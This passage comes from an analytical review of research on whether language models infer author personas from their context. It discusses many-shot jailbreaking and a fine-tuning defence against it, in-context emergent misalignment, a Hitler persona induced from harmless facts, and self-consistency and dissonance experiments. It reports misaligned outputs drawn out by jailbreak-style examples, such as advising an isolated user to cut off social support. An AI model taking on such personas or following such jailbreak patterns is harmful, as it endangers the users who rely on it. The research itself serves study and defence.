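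Later work also changed the rate. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and others were transcripts in which an assistant misbehaved repeatedly but replied properly at the end. They also used a filter that removes speaker labels from the user's text. Together, the two methods made the curve much flatter, and on some tests completely flat.

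After 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, the original model gave an acceptable reply only 3 or 4 per cent of the time, depending on which of two AI judges assessed it. The fine-tuned model did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time. On three sets of harmful requests, fine-tuning raised the rate of acceptable replies from 54–79 per cent to 96–99 per cent. The filter alone was enough on those three sets, but it left most of the insults in place.

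Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier results to their training examples, which included transcripts with unfamiliar speaker labels. Their model was small and had a context window of only 8,192 tokens, so the curve might start to fall again in longer contexts. On one set of requests the curve was still falling slightly, and they projected that the behaviour would return in prompts about four times longer than that window. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary use, as the judges preferred the original model's replies when they compared long, harmless conversations side by side.

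The fine-tuned model could still learn from examples in general. It did as well as before at working out from examples alone how to relabel a string of ones and zeros. So the training had made it discount one kind of evidence, the bad behaviour of earlier assistants in the transcript.

In this case, fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples produced something that looks like a drive. But the behavior is also an accurate prediction of the latest training data, in which the assistant always recovers.

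### A persona or a pattern?

An S-shaped curve can't show that a model has inferred a persona. Networks produce probabilities by computing a score for each token and passing the scores through an exponential function. With two possible answers, any steady rise in one score relative to the other makes that answer's probability follow an S-shaped curve. The task with swapped labels involved no character, yet Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicted its results with a correlation of 0.96. Anil and colleagues also showed that simplified models of induction heads, the copying mechanism described earlier, can produce power laws like the measured ones.

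Simple copying can't explain the persona results, because "yes" and "no" were equally common and the right answer depended on what each statement meant. But the model could have learned a rule about the statements without representing a person who believed them. The assistant normally rejects these personas, so "give the opposite of your usual answer" would fit most of the examples about as well as "answer as a psychopath would". Following the first rule is nearly the same as the swapped-label task.

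Some evidence also suggests that examples do more than supply information about a character. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a few examples of safe replies to two kinds of instruction. The examples raised the rate of safe replies by 2.0 per cent on average when the instruction described a role, such as a safe assistant, but lowered it by 6.6 per cent when the instruction described a task, such as writing safe responses. If the examples were only evidence of a safe character, they should have helped in both cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples drew attention away from the task instruction, an effect that neither formula includes.

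A better way to test whether a model has adopted a persona or only learned a pattern is to ask it about something the examples never mentioned. A model that has inferred it is playing a psychopath should also say it would lie to a friend for money, but there is no particular reason to expect this from a model that has only learned to reverse its answers to a questionnaire.

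## Whether models infer traits they were not shown

If a model infers what a text's author is like, its predictions should also change on subjects the text hasn't mentioned. Checking whether it predicts traits missing from the context is therefore a stronger test of author inference than looking for S-shaped curves.

Suppose 90 per cent of the advisers in the training text are careful and 10 per cent are reckless. Careful advisers recommend a wild investment 5 per cent of the time and tell people not to bother with a seat belt 2 per cent of the time. For reckless advisers, the figures are 80 and 50 per cent. Before reading anything, a perfect predictor gives the bad seat-belt advice a probability of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. Each wild investment tip multiplies the odds that the adviser is reckless by 16. After two tips, the probability that the adviser is reckless is 0.97 and the probability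 of bad seat-belt advice is 0.48, although the text hasn't mentioned cars. A model that had learned only to recommend wild investments would stay at 0.068.

A model can infer a trait it was not shown only if that trait goes together with the shown traits in the training text. If reckless investors wore seat belts as often as everyone else, a perfect predictor would learn nothing about seat belts from their investment tips. So a model that fails to show an unseen trait may still have inferred an author.

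### How far copying can go

The rival explanation is that the model repeats patterns without estimating who wrote them. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head, which copies whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. Networks seem to form these heads because copying so often helps predict the next token. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a network a separate copying component. The rest of the network then formed only 4 induction heads in one test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

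After a run of investment tips, an induction head can't produce advice about seat belts, because the context contains none to copy.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some attention heads copy the meaning of whole words rather than the exact text. When the researchers disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. An insult in new words is weak evidence that a model has inferred a rude author, because it could be a paraphrase of an earlier insult. An opinion on a new subject is better evidence.

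Copying doesn't explain much of how large models learn from examples, though. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose activity encodes the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this activity to a model as it processes a prompt without examples can make it perform the task. They disabled each kind of head in 12 models given ten examples of simple tasks. Disabling function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the top function vector heads stayed intact.

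A more serious alternative to the persona account is that the model infers a task. From two wild investment tips, it might infer that its task is to give bad advice on any subject, including seat belts.

### Yes and no to nonsense

In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Feng and Radmard stripped the evidence about a persona down to a series of yeses and noes. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They prompted a model to be either safe or dangerous in one area, such as medical, financial or sports advice, and had it answer questions where safety mattered.
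2. They then asked it nonsensical questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and recorded the log odds of "yes" against "no".
3. They kept the questions that best separated the two personas, and gave each one the answer that was relatively more likely from one persona than from the other. If both usually answered "no" but the dangerous persona was more inclined to "yes", then "yes" stood for danger.
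4. They put only these questions and answers into a new conversation and measured how the model's leanings on safety questions had changed.

The control was a conversation with the same questions in the same order but with random answers. Feng and Radmard didn't rely on the advice the model happened to write. They took answers that each persona had written in advance and measured the average log probability per token that the model gave to them. If ℓ(safe | c) and ℓ(dangerous | c) are these averages after the chosen answers, and r stands for the random ones, the score is

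[ℓ(safe | c) − ℓ(dangerous | c)] − [ℓ(safe | r) − ℓ(dangerous | r)]

A negative score means that the yeses and noes moved the model towards dangerous advice, though the safe advice may still be more probable. For example, if the safe advice's lead over the dangerous advice shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, the score is −0.2.

In Mistral Small 24B, answers from the dangerous persona made the score more negative in every area, including areas that the original prompt hadn't covered. The score for sports advice changed the most, whichever area the answers came from. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent, and only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every area. The score for financial advice barely changed, and even the answers collected after financial advice affected the other areas more.

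Feng and Radmard also tried removing the persona prompt before collecting the yes and no answers, while leaving the dangerous advice in the conversation. In Mistral, this consistently reversed the effect: answers collected after dangerous advice made the model safer. They suggest that the model reacted to the unexplained advice by adopting a "defensive" persona, which the answers then passed on. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and because it could explain a shift in either direction, it needs a separate check on which persona the model adopted. In Llama, removing the prompt made the answers collected after sports advice better at steering sports advice.

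The selection in the third step amplified the effect. If each of 20 answers is only 1.2 times as likely from the dangerous persona, together they favour it by about 38 to 1, and picking the most informative questions raises that ratio further. Selection alone wouldn't produce a consistent effect in a model that couldn't use the answers, so the experiment shows that a model can infer a persona from answers selected using its own tendencies. A yes-or-no answer in ordinary conversation probably carries much less information about the speaker.

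Feng and Radmard meant their design to exclude a known way of passing on traits through unrelated text. In "subliminal learning", a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to like owls too. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examines one proposed cause, "token entanglement", which is a link inside the model between particular numbers and particular animals. Feng and Radmard did no training, so changed weights can't explain their results. The two contexts also contained the same questions, so a link between, say, "teaspoons" and danger would have affected both equally.

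The words "yes" and "no" could still have associations of their own. If the safe persona's set contained more "no" answers, the model might have become more inclined to refuse without inferring anything about a persona. Random answers don't control for this, because about half of them are "yes" and half "no". Shuffling each set's answers among its questions would control for it, because that would keep the number of "no" answers the same and destroy the rest of the code.

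Feng and Radmard didn't test whether the model gave the answers more weight than they deserved, so the effect isn't evidence of a drive.

### Bad advice on other subjects

"Emergent misalignment" is the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code or other narrow bad data. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that bad examples in the context could have the same effect without changing the weights. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

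In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what triggers the effect. They gave a model eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as example prompts and responses followed by a new question, or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 questions on other matters, and another model judged whether the answers were coherent and misaligned.

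Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 per cent of the time with the examples and less than 1 per cent of the time with the documents. The gap remained on the 35 questions furthest from money, physical risk, medicine and crime, where the rate was 29 per cent after the financial examples and 31 per cent after the sports ones. When one user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off the user's social support to force them to "sink or swim".

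Results for other models varied. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 11 percentage points for financial advice, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect only when the examples stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent.

In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts as the model refused more often. If the examples only added evidence for a reckless persona, the effect should have grown or levelled off. Perhaps a long run of bad advice starts to look like an attack, which post-training has taught the model to resist.

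The persona account predicts the difference between examples and documents, because reckless advice from the assistant is evidence about the assistant, while a quoted document is mostly evidence about whoever wrote it. The difference also counts against an explanation based on vocabulary, because the model read the same advice in both cases.

But another of Liu and colleagues' experiments fits the persona account less well. They placed the bad advice in real earlier turns, as the assistant's own replies. Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers at most 4.8 per cent of the time, even though these replies should have been excellent evidence of the assistant's character. When the researchers also told Gemini to keep to the earlier pattern, the rate rose by about 45 percentage points, and it rose by as much when the advice had come from a software tool instead of the assistant. Grok followed the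 instruction mainly when the advice was in the assistant's turns.

This looks more like inferring a task than an author. The example format ends with a blank for the model to fill in, which implies that it should continue the pattern, and the explicit instruction has the same effect. Telling the model to continue harmless documents produced no misaligned answers, so the bad content mattered too, but any model that follows instructions would show the same difference. Post-training might also have taught the models to recover from their own bad replies, as Ackerman and Panickssery's training did. On either explanation, the low rates are evidence against a strong drive to stay consistent with earlier replies.

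### A whole person from harmless facts

When a model behaves badly after seeing examples of bad behaviour, it is hard to tell whether it has inferred a bad person or just bad behaviour in general. Berczi, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by using harmless facts. They gave models questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's birthplace, favourite music and daily habits, none of which named him or expressed a political view. They then asked for the model's name and other personal details, and separately asked questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

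Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time with about six facts, and nearly always with about ten. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from 91 to 74, partly because the persona made little difference to many of them. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90 per cent of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

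The context contained no opinions about power or human beings, so the model can't have copied them. It had to connect the facts with a particular man and then use what it had learned about him in pretraining. It may still have treated this as a role-playing task. In early follow-up work, Berczi and colleagues found that the model sometimes, but not always, showed awareness that it was imitating someone.

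They also mixed Hitler facts, marked with a tag, with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary assistant. The model then answered as Hitler almost every time a question was tagged, and more like the assistant when it wasn't. Putting the tags on the assistant's answers instead reversed the pattern. The same context could therefore contain two characters, as a transcript with two speakers does. A general slide towards bad behaviour would have affected the answers to both kinds of question.

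The method failed with other data. Up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or old names for birds produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on such data does change it. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these facts point less clearly to a familiar character. That can't fully explain the bird result, because fine-tuning on the old names brings out a nineteenth-century voice, so the model evidently has one. The examples in the context may have been too weak to outweigh the assistant persona.

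A model can also infer a persona from the format of its context. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to be Hitler and then put an ordinary assistant's answers in its context. In the versions with the least training, the first four to eight answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler, even though the content of each answer was evidence against that identity. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer layout resembled the training data and brought out the persona before the content could suppress it.

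### Persona weights inside the network

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for a running estimate of the persona in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity. Each context was a list of first-person statements by a psychopath, a science enthusiast or an agreeable person, followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". At the end of that line, they recorded the activity h and fitted it as a blend of three directions, one per persona:

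h ≈ average activity + Σ β_k θ_k, with Σ β_k = 1

Here θ_k, the direction for persona k, is the average activity after separate lists of 128 statements by that persona, measured relative to the overall average. The weight β_k is the amount of that direction in the blend.

| Psychopath's statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the psychopath | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

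After 128 statements, the weight on the right persona averaged 0.96 across the three. A similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly the same result. When the context consisted of yes-or-no questions instead, with five personas to choose from, the weight in Llama reached only about 0.7. But the weight had a correlation of 0.92 with the log odds of the persona's answers, so it was at least closely related to what the model would write.

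The 0.96 figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Yan and colleagues built the directions from lists of 128 statements, so another list of 128 by the same persona should produce similar activity even if the network responds only to the kind of words it reads. They also reported the layer with the clearest separation, although a later layer gave similar results. The weights aren't strictly probabilities either, since one reached 1.04.

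Yan and colleagues then mixed statements by the psychopath and the science enthusiast in lists of 32. The weight on the psychopath rose almost in proportion to the psychopath's share of the statements, which they take as a sign of graded belief. But a reader using Bayes' rule to choose between two pure personas should reach a more extreme weight. If each statement were four times as likely from its own persona as from the other, a list that was three-quarters psychopathic would favour the psychopath by more than four billion to one, and the weight should be close to 1. A weight near three-quarters looks more like a running average of the statements. However, a reader who allowed for scientifically minded psychopaths might also arrive at an intermediate weight, so the result doesn't rule out author inference.

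In both models, the pattern was already visible after the first layer, before the network had much chance to infer anything subtle about character. Yan and colleagues point out that the task only requires pooling the statements into a summary, which a single layer of attention can do. They haven't yet tested whether changing the models' weights changes what the models write. Because the statements and the directions came from the same personas, the experiment can't show whether the models inferred traits they weren't shown.

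### Person, direction, task or style

Another possibility is that networks have a general direction for good and bad behaviour, and that bad examples push the activity along it without the network estimating a person at all. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that when a model is fine-tuned on bad data about one subject, becoming bad in general gives a lower loss and is more robust to disturbance than becoming bad only on that subject.

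In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is one such direction. They fine-tuned an OLMo model on bad medical advice, and it gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own "misalignment direction" cut this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

Li and colleagues also reject the persona account of fine-tuned models. Those models misbehaved less on questions whose internal representations were further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and misbehaviour. The average correlation was −0.08 when the original models were instead told to be evil, and +0.43 when they were shown eight evil answers. So bad examples in the context don't seem to act like fine-tuning. However, the distances were measured from a set of insecure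 code, while the eight examples answered general questions, so there was little reason to expect misbehaviour to fade with distance from the code.

The direction and persona accounts may partly describe the same thing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found individual features in four open models that could raise the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A network may therefore learn its "bad" direction from reading about bad characters.

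The experiments on context separate the explanations better:

| Result | Copying or style | General direction | Task | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial examples lead to bad answers elsewhere | Only the tone | Yes | If the task is broad | Yes |
| The same advice in documents has almost no effect | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same advice in the assistant's earlier turns has little effect | No | No | Yes | Only if training has taught the model to recover |
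| Harmless facts about Hitler change other answers | No | Not by itself | As role-play | Yes |
| Yes-or-no answers to nonsense shift safety advice | Only if the number of noes matters | Yes | No | Yes |

No single explanation easily covers every row. The persona account works best for the harmless facts and the nonsense questions, and the task account works best for the assistant's earlier turns. A model could well make both kinds of inference, using the format to infer whether to continue a pattern and the content to infer what kind of person would write it.

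A cleaner test would use a character whose good and bad traits don't usually go together. Suppose the context describes an uncle who gambles, drives too fast and likes fireworks, and such uncles are usually generous in stories. If the model infers a person, it should have him give terrible advice about savings but also lend his nephew the rent. If the context instead pushes the model towards bad behaviour in general, the uncle should also become meaner.

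## Whether a model favours what it said itself

In a long conversation, much of the evidence for a persona consists of the model's own earlier replies, and any good predictor should use it. A model with a drive to keep its persona consistent would also give its own words more weight than that evidence justifies. Several experiments help test for this extra weight by changing who appears to have written part of the context, or whether the model appeared to choose what it wrote.

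### Sticking to a first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open chat model, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked for a final answer and included advice from a fictional second language model. They varied whether this adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and described it as anything from 50 to 100 per cent accurate. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

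Averaged over all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1 per cent when it could. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. When the adviser agreed or gave no answer, Gemma never changed an answer it could see.

Random sampling accounts for some of the changes of answer when the first one was hidden. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 will give a different answer on an independent second attempt 18 per cent of the time. Gemma's probabilities are therefore more informative than its choices. Kumaran and colleagues adjusted these probabilities on a large set of questions so that they roughly matched how often Gemma was right. Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer gave Gemma no information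 beyond what it could work out from the question.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues compared these confidence levels with those of an ideal observer, which starts from Gemma's initial confidence and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. If an adviser who is right with probability r disagrees, then

odds on the first answer after the advice = odds before × (1 − r)/r

If Gemma is 80 per cent confident in its first answer and a 70 per cent accurate adviser disagrees, the odds on that answer should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, or 63 per cent confidence. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below this ideal, with confidence measured from 0 to 1.

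| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With no advice and no visible answer, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right. Seeing its own answer made it overconfident, and a disagreeing adviser made it lose far too much confidence. When the answer was hidden, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far. When the answer was visible, disagreement still moved it twice as far as it should have, after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The +0.09 in the bottom right corner is small because two large errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

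The overreaction is clearest with an adviser who is 50 per cent accurate. On a question with two options, such an adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its advice is no reason to switch. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden and this adviser disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above 77 per cent. With a 70 per cent accurate adviser, an ideal observer switches only if its initial confidence was below 70 per cent, but Gemma's threshold was 96 per cent.

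One of the four tests for a drive was whether a model discounts evidence against its position. Gemma instead gave such evidence extra weight. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has taught chat models to defer to criticism. If so, this deference could be masking a drive to stay consistent, so the result is evidence against a strong drive but doesn't rule out a weak one.

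### Whose answer was it?

Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying them. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own correct answers. So it was reading the question again, although it still kept the obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

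Another possibility was that Gemma trusts anything in its context over what it remembers from training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the context. Gemma changed its mind 33.2 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 17.2 per cent when it was visible, much as before.

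In the most important control, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. This removed the effect of seeing the answer. Gemma's final answer differed from the first one 31.3 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was visible.

This pattern makes little sense if the visible answer serves only as evidence about the city. Gemma can work out its own answer again, so seeing it should add nothing, whereas a second model's answer might reflect information that Gemma lacks. An ideal observer would therefore give more weight to the other model's answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from "a drive for self-consistency", a phrase Feng and Radmard also use. Kumaran's group also suggests that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence that led to it, but in that case another model's answer should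 have had some effect too.

Someone who has just answered "b" and has heard nothing new will nearly always answer "b" again, while another person's "b" is weak evidence of what they will choose. Gemma's confidence score is the probability it gives to "a" or "b" after the words "My final answer is:", so the score is partly a prediction of what the speaker will do. A model that had learned how people behave in such exchanges would stick to its own earlier answer when it could see it, and ignore the same answer from someone else.

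Gemma would show a drive if it kept its answers more often than the speakers in its training text keep theirs. When it could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, it kept the answer about 61 per cent of the time. If quiz contestants in the training text keep theirs equally often when a friend disagrees, Gemma is only predicting well. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal judge of latitudes, not with such contestants, so we don't know whether it keeps its answers more often than they do.

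GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. The study didn't include base models, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

### An essay about Putin

Similarly, people who write an essay against their own opinion often come to agree with the essay a little, especially if they believe they chose to write it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, they shift their opinion to relieve the discomfort of having acted against their beliefs.

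In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution. They then said the next task was separate, told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and draw on its broad knowledge, and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic record and his vision. In the first study, with 50 conversations for each kind of essay, GPT-4o rated Putin about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay than after the unrelated one, and about one standard deviation lower after a hostile essay.

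In half of the second study's 900 conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other. Psychologists give human volunteers the same instruction. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

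| Essay | Ordered | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Relative to the unrelated essay, the shift was about 30 per cent larger in both directions when GPT-4o was free to choose. GPT-4o may have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, and these may have produced a larger shift. To test this, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the quality and tone of all 600 essays about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

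"Kernels of Selfhood" concludes that GPT-4o has the beginnings of a humanlike drive towards consistency and something that functions like a sense of self. It adds that this is probably a form of mimicry and that the results give no sign of consciousness.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey disputed this in a letter to the journal, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025). They repeated the first study three times, and in some of the conversations the essay came from the user instead of GPT-4o. The ratings moved toward the essay's position whoever had written it. They argue that all text in the context affects what a model writes next, so the result can be explained without a self or dissonance.

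In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues denied treating GPT-4o as a person, noting that they had described its behaviour as mimicry. They also reported new data and argued that these invalidate the critics' evidence.

The critics are right that an essay can change a model's ratings even if the model has no attachment to its own words. But they didn't repeat the second study, so the effect of choice still needs an explanation. They also go too far in arguing that a model can't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Labels in the context show who is speaking, and changing the attribution alone removed the effect in Gemma.

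### The essay as evidence about its author

A predictor could produce the effect of choice without any dissonance. Suppose a writer is equally likely to admire or dislike Putin. If someone orders a favourable essay, admirers and critics both write one, so the essay is not evidence of the writer's opinion. If the writer is free to refuse, perhaps 95 per cent of admirers would write it but only 60 per cent of critics. The essay then raises the probability that the writer is an admirer from 50 to 61 per cent. A model that predicts what this writer thinks of Putin should therefore give a higher rating when the writer was free to refuse than when the essay was ordered.

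Self-perception theory is a similar rival to dissonance in human psychology. It holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would, and need not feel any discomfort. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which concerns how avatars change their users' behaviour, describes how psychologists came to accept both theories. Self-perception seems to fit cases where people's attitudes are vague, and dissonance fits clear conflicts between belief and action. Lehr and colleagues also mention self-perception, but argue that any such theory requires a self. A model that infers the opinions of the character it is writing needs a representation of that character, which is a much weaker requirement than having a self.

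Inference from choice explains only part of the result. The shift was about three-quarters as large when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write, and in that case a perfect predictor should have learned almost nothing about the writer. That shift could come from the essay's arguments and tone, or from a guess that the person who asked for a favourable essay would like a favourable rating. The instruction to ignore the essay was meant to prevent such guesses, but it may not have worked. People usually change their attitudes little when they have no choice, so in this respect GPT-4o was less humanlike than the headline result suggests.

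A direct test would give GPT-4o the same exchange between two other people and ask it to predict the essayist's opinion of Putin. If choice raised this prediction as much as it raised GPT-4o's own ratings, inference would be enough to explain the effect. If GPT-4o's own ratings rose more, a drive might explain the difference.

The effect may also depend heavily on how researchers set up the experiment. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) put simulated people through three classic experiments on attitude change. Some of the simulated people followed reasoning steps taken from a psychological theory. Those in the minimal version, which lacked these steps, showed no change of attitude in any condition.

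Models may also reproduce the results of experiments described in their training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether models go along with a group that unanimously gives a wrong answer, as many people did in a famous study by Solomon Asch. None of the models conformed at first. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform, sometimes stating the correct answer and then overriding it. Lehr and colleagues didn't name their experiment, but they used its standard wording, which GPT-4o might have recognised. If it did, the effect of choice could come from GPT-4o predicting how a volunteer in such a study behaves.

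### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own mistakes can also shape what it does next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. On every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

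If a model's accuracy per step is always p, and it never recovers from an error, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps at which this chance falls to one half is

ln(0.5)/ln(p)

which is about 69 steps for an accuracy of 99 per cent. The models did worse than their early accuracy implied because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Earlier errors didn't count against later steps. If a model wrongly had a total of 40 and the next number was 5, the researchers marked 45 as a correct step.

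Longer contexts are harder for models, so Sinha and colleagues had to separate the effect of length from the effect of the mistakes. They rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfectly accurate. Every model's accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Longer contexts reduced the accuracy of larger models less, but errors affected them no less than smaller models. They report a similar effect in more realistic tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website.

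We would expect this from a model that estimates what kind of speaker it is writing. Suppose 98 per cent of clerks get 1 per cent of their sums wrong, and the other 2 per cent get 30 per cent wrong. Before seeing any of a clerk's work, a predictor would put the chance of an error at 1.6 per cent. If the clerk then makes three errors in ten sums, he is almost certainly one of the careless ones, and the predicted chance of an error on the next sum rises to 29 per cent. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors. This loop resembles the delusions described earlier, except that here the model can check every answer against the list.

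The experiment doesn't show that models favour their own words, because the researchers wrote the errors and always placed them in the model's turns. Attributing the same errors to the user would test whether it matters who made them. Until someone does this, simple imitation of the answers in the context would explain the result.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible reason is that their reasoning started afresh on each turn and didn't refer back to the old answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or check their work wasn't enough, but removing the earlier turns from the context helped. A model with a strong general drive to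 stay in character would have kept making mistakes while it reasoned.

Sinha and colleagues connect their result to 2023 work by Zhang and colleagues on how hallucinations "snowball", with one false statement leading to others. Similarly, agreeing to a mild request can make a model more likely to comply with a later one. Next-token prediction would produce this effect if speakers who agree once tend to agree again.

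### How a model could recognise its own text

In these experiments, labels in the context marked which words were the model's. A model might recognise its own words even without a label. It has no memory of writing them, but it can compare them with its predictions.

Surprise, the log loss on a single token, is a useful clue to whether a model wrote a text. When a model samples from its own probabilities, its average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to "grumbled" and 0.1 to "laughed". Its average surprise is 0.47 bits on its own text, but 1.74 bits on text by an author who writes "laughed" half the time and "grumbled" the other half. Over a hundred such choices, the expected difference is about 127 bits, so even a short passage could be enough to show whether the model wrote it.

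*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models react differently to their own text than to other models' text. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Each model's next-token predictions were most confident (had the lowest average entropy) on its own answers. The effect was strongest when the text appeared as the assistant's reply, but in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct it remained when the text was in the user's turn or had no chat formatting.

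The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same answers. In chat models, the gap was close to zero at about 2 billion weights and grew to between 0.14 and 0.58 bits per token at about 70 billion.

G. and Lindsey also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The base model didn't distinguish its own text from that of other models. After supervised fine-tuning it did, but only in the assistant's turns. Direct preference optimisation extended the effect to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. Pretraining alone didn't produce the effect, but supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss function, so the choice of training text must matter. Post-training shows the model a great deal of text by one author, the assistant.

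The effect also depends on the persona. When all five models played a pirate, each still had the lowest entropy on its own pirate text. When Llama played eight characters and read what each had written, its entropy was lowest when it read as the same character that had written the text, and lowest of all when that character was the default assistant.

Part of the explanation seems to be that low surprise makes a model more certain. G. and Lindsey added a single token to a context, chosen to be more or less surprising, and measured how the entropy changed. If H is the entropy before the token, S the surprise at the token and ΔH the change in entropy, their results roughly fit

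ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The constant a was positive and similar for base and chat models, so an unexpectedly surprising token made both less certain. But β was near zero for ordinary web text and strongly negative in chats, so in a chat the entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Some of this difference may arise because the chat measurements were taken at the start of a reply, where the first word can determine much of what follows. Pushing the network's activity towards its representation of high surprise also raised the entropy, so the link between surprise and entropy is at least partly causal.

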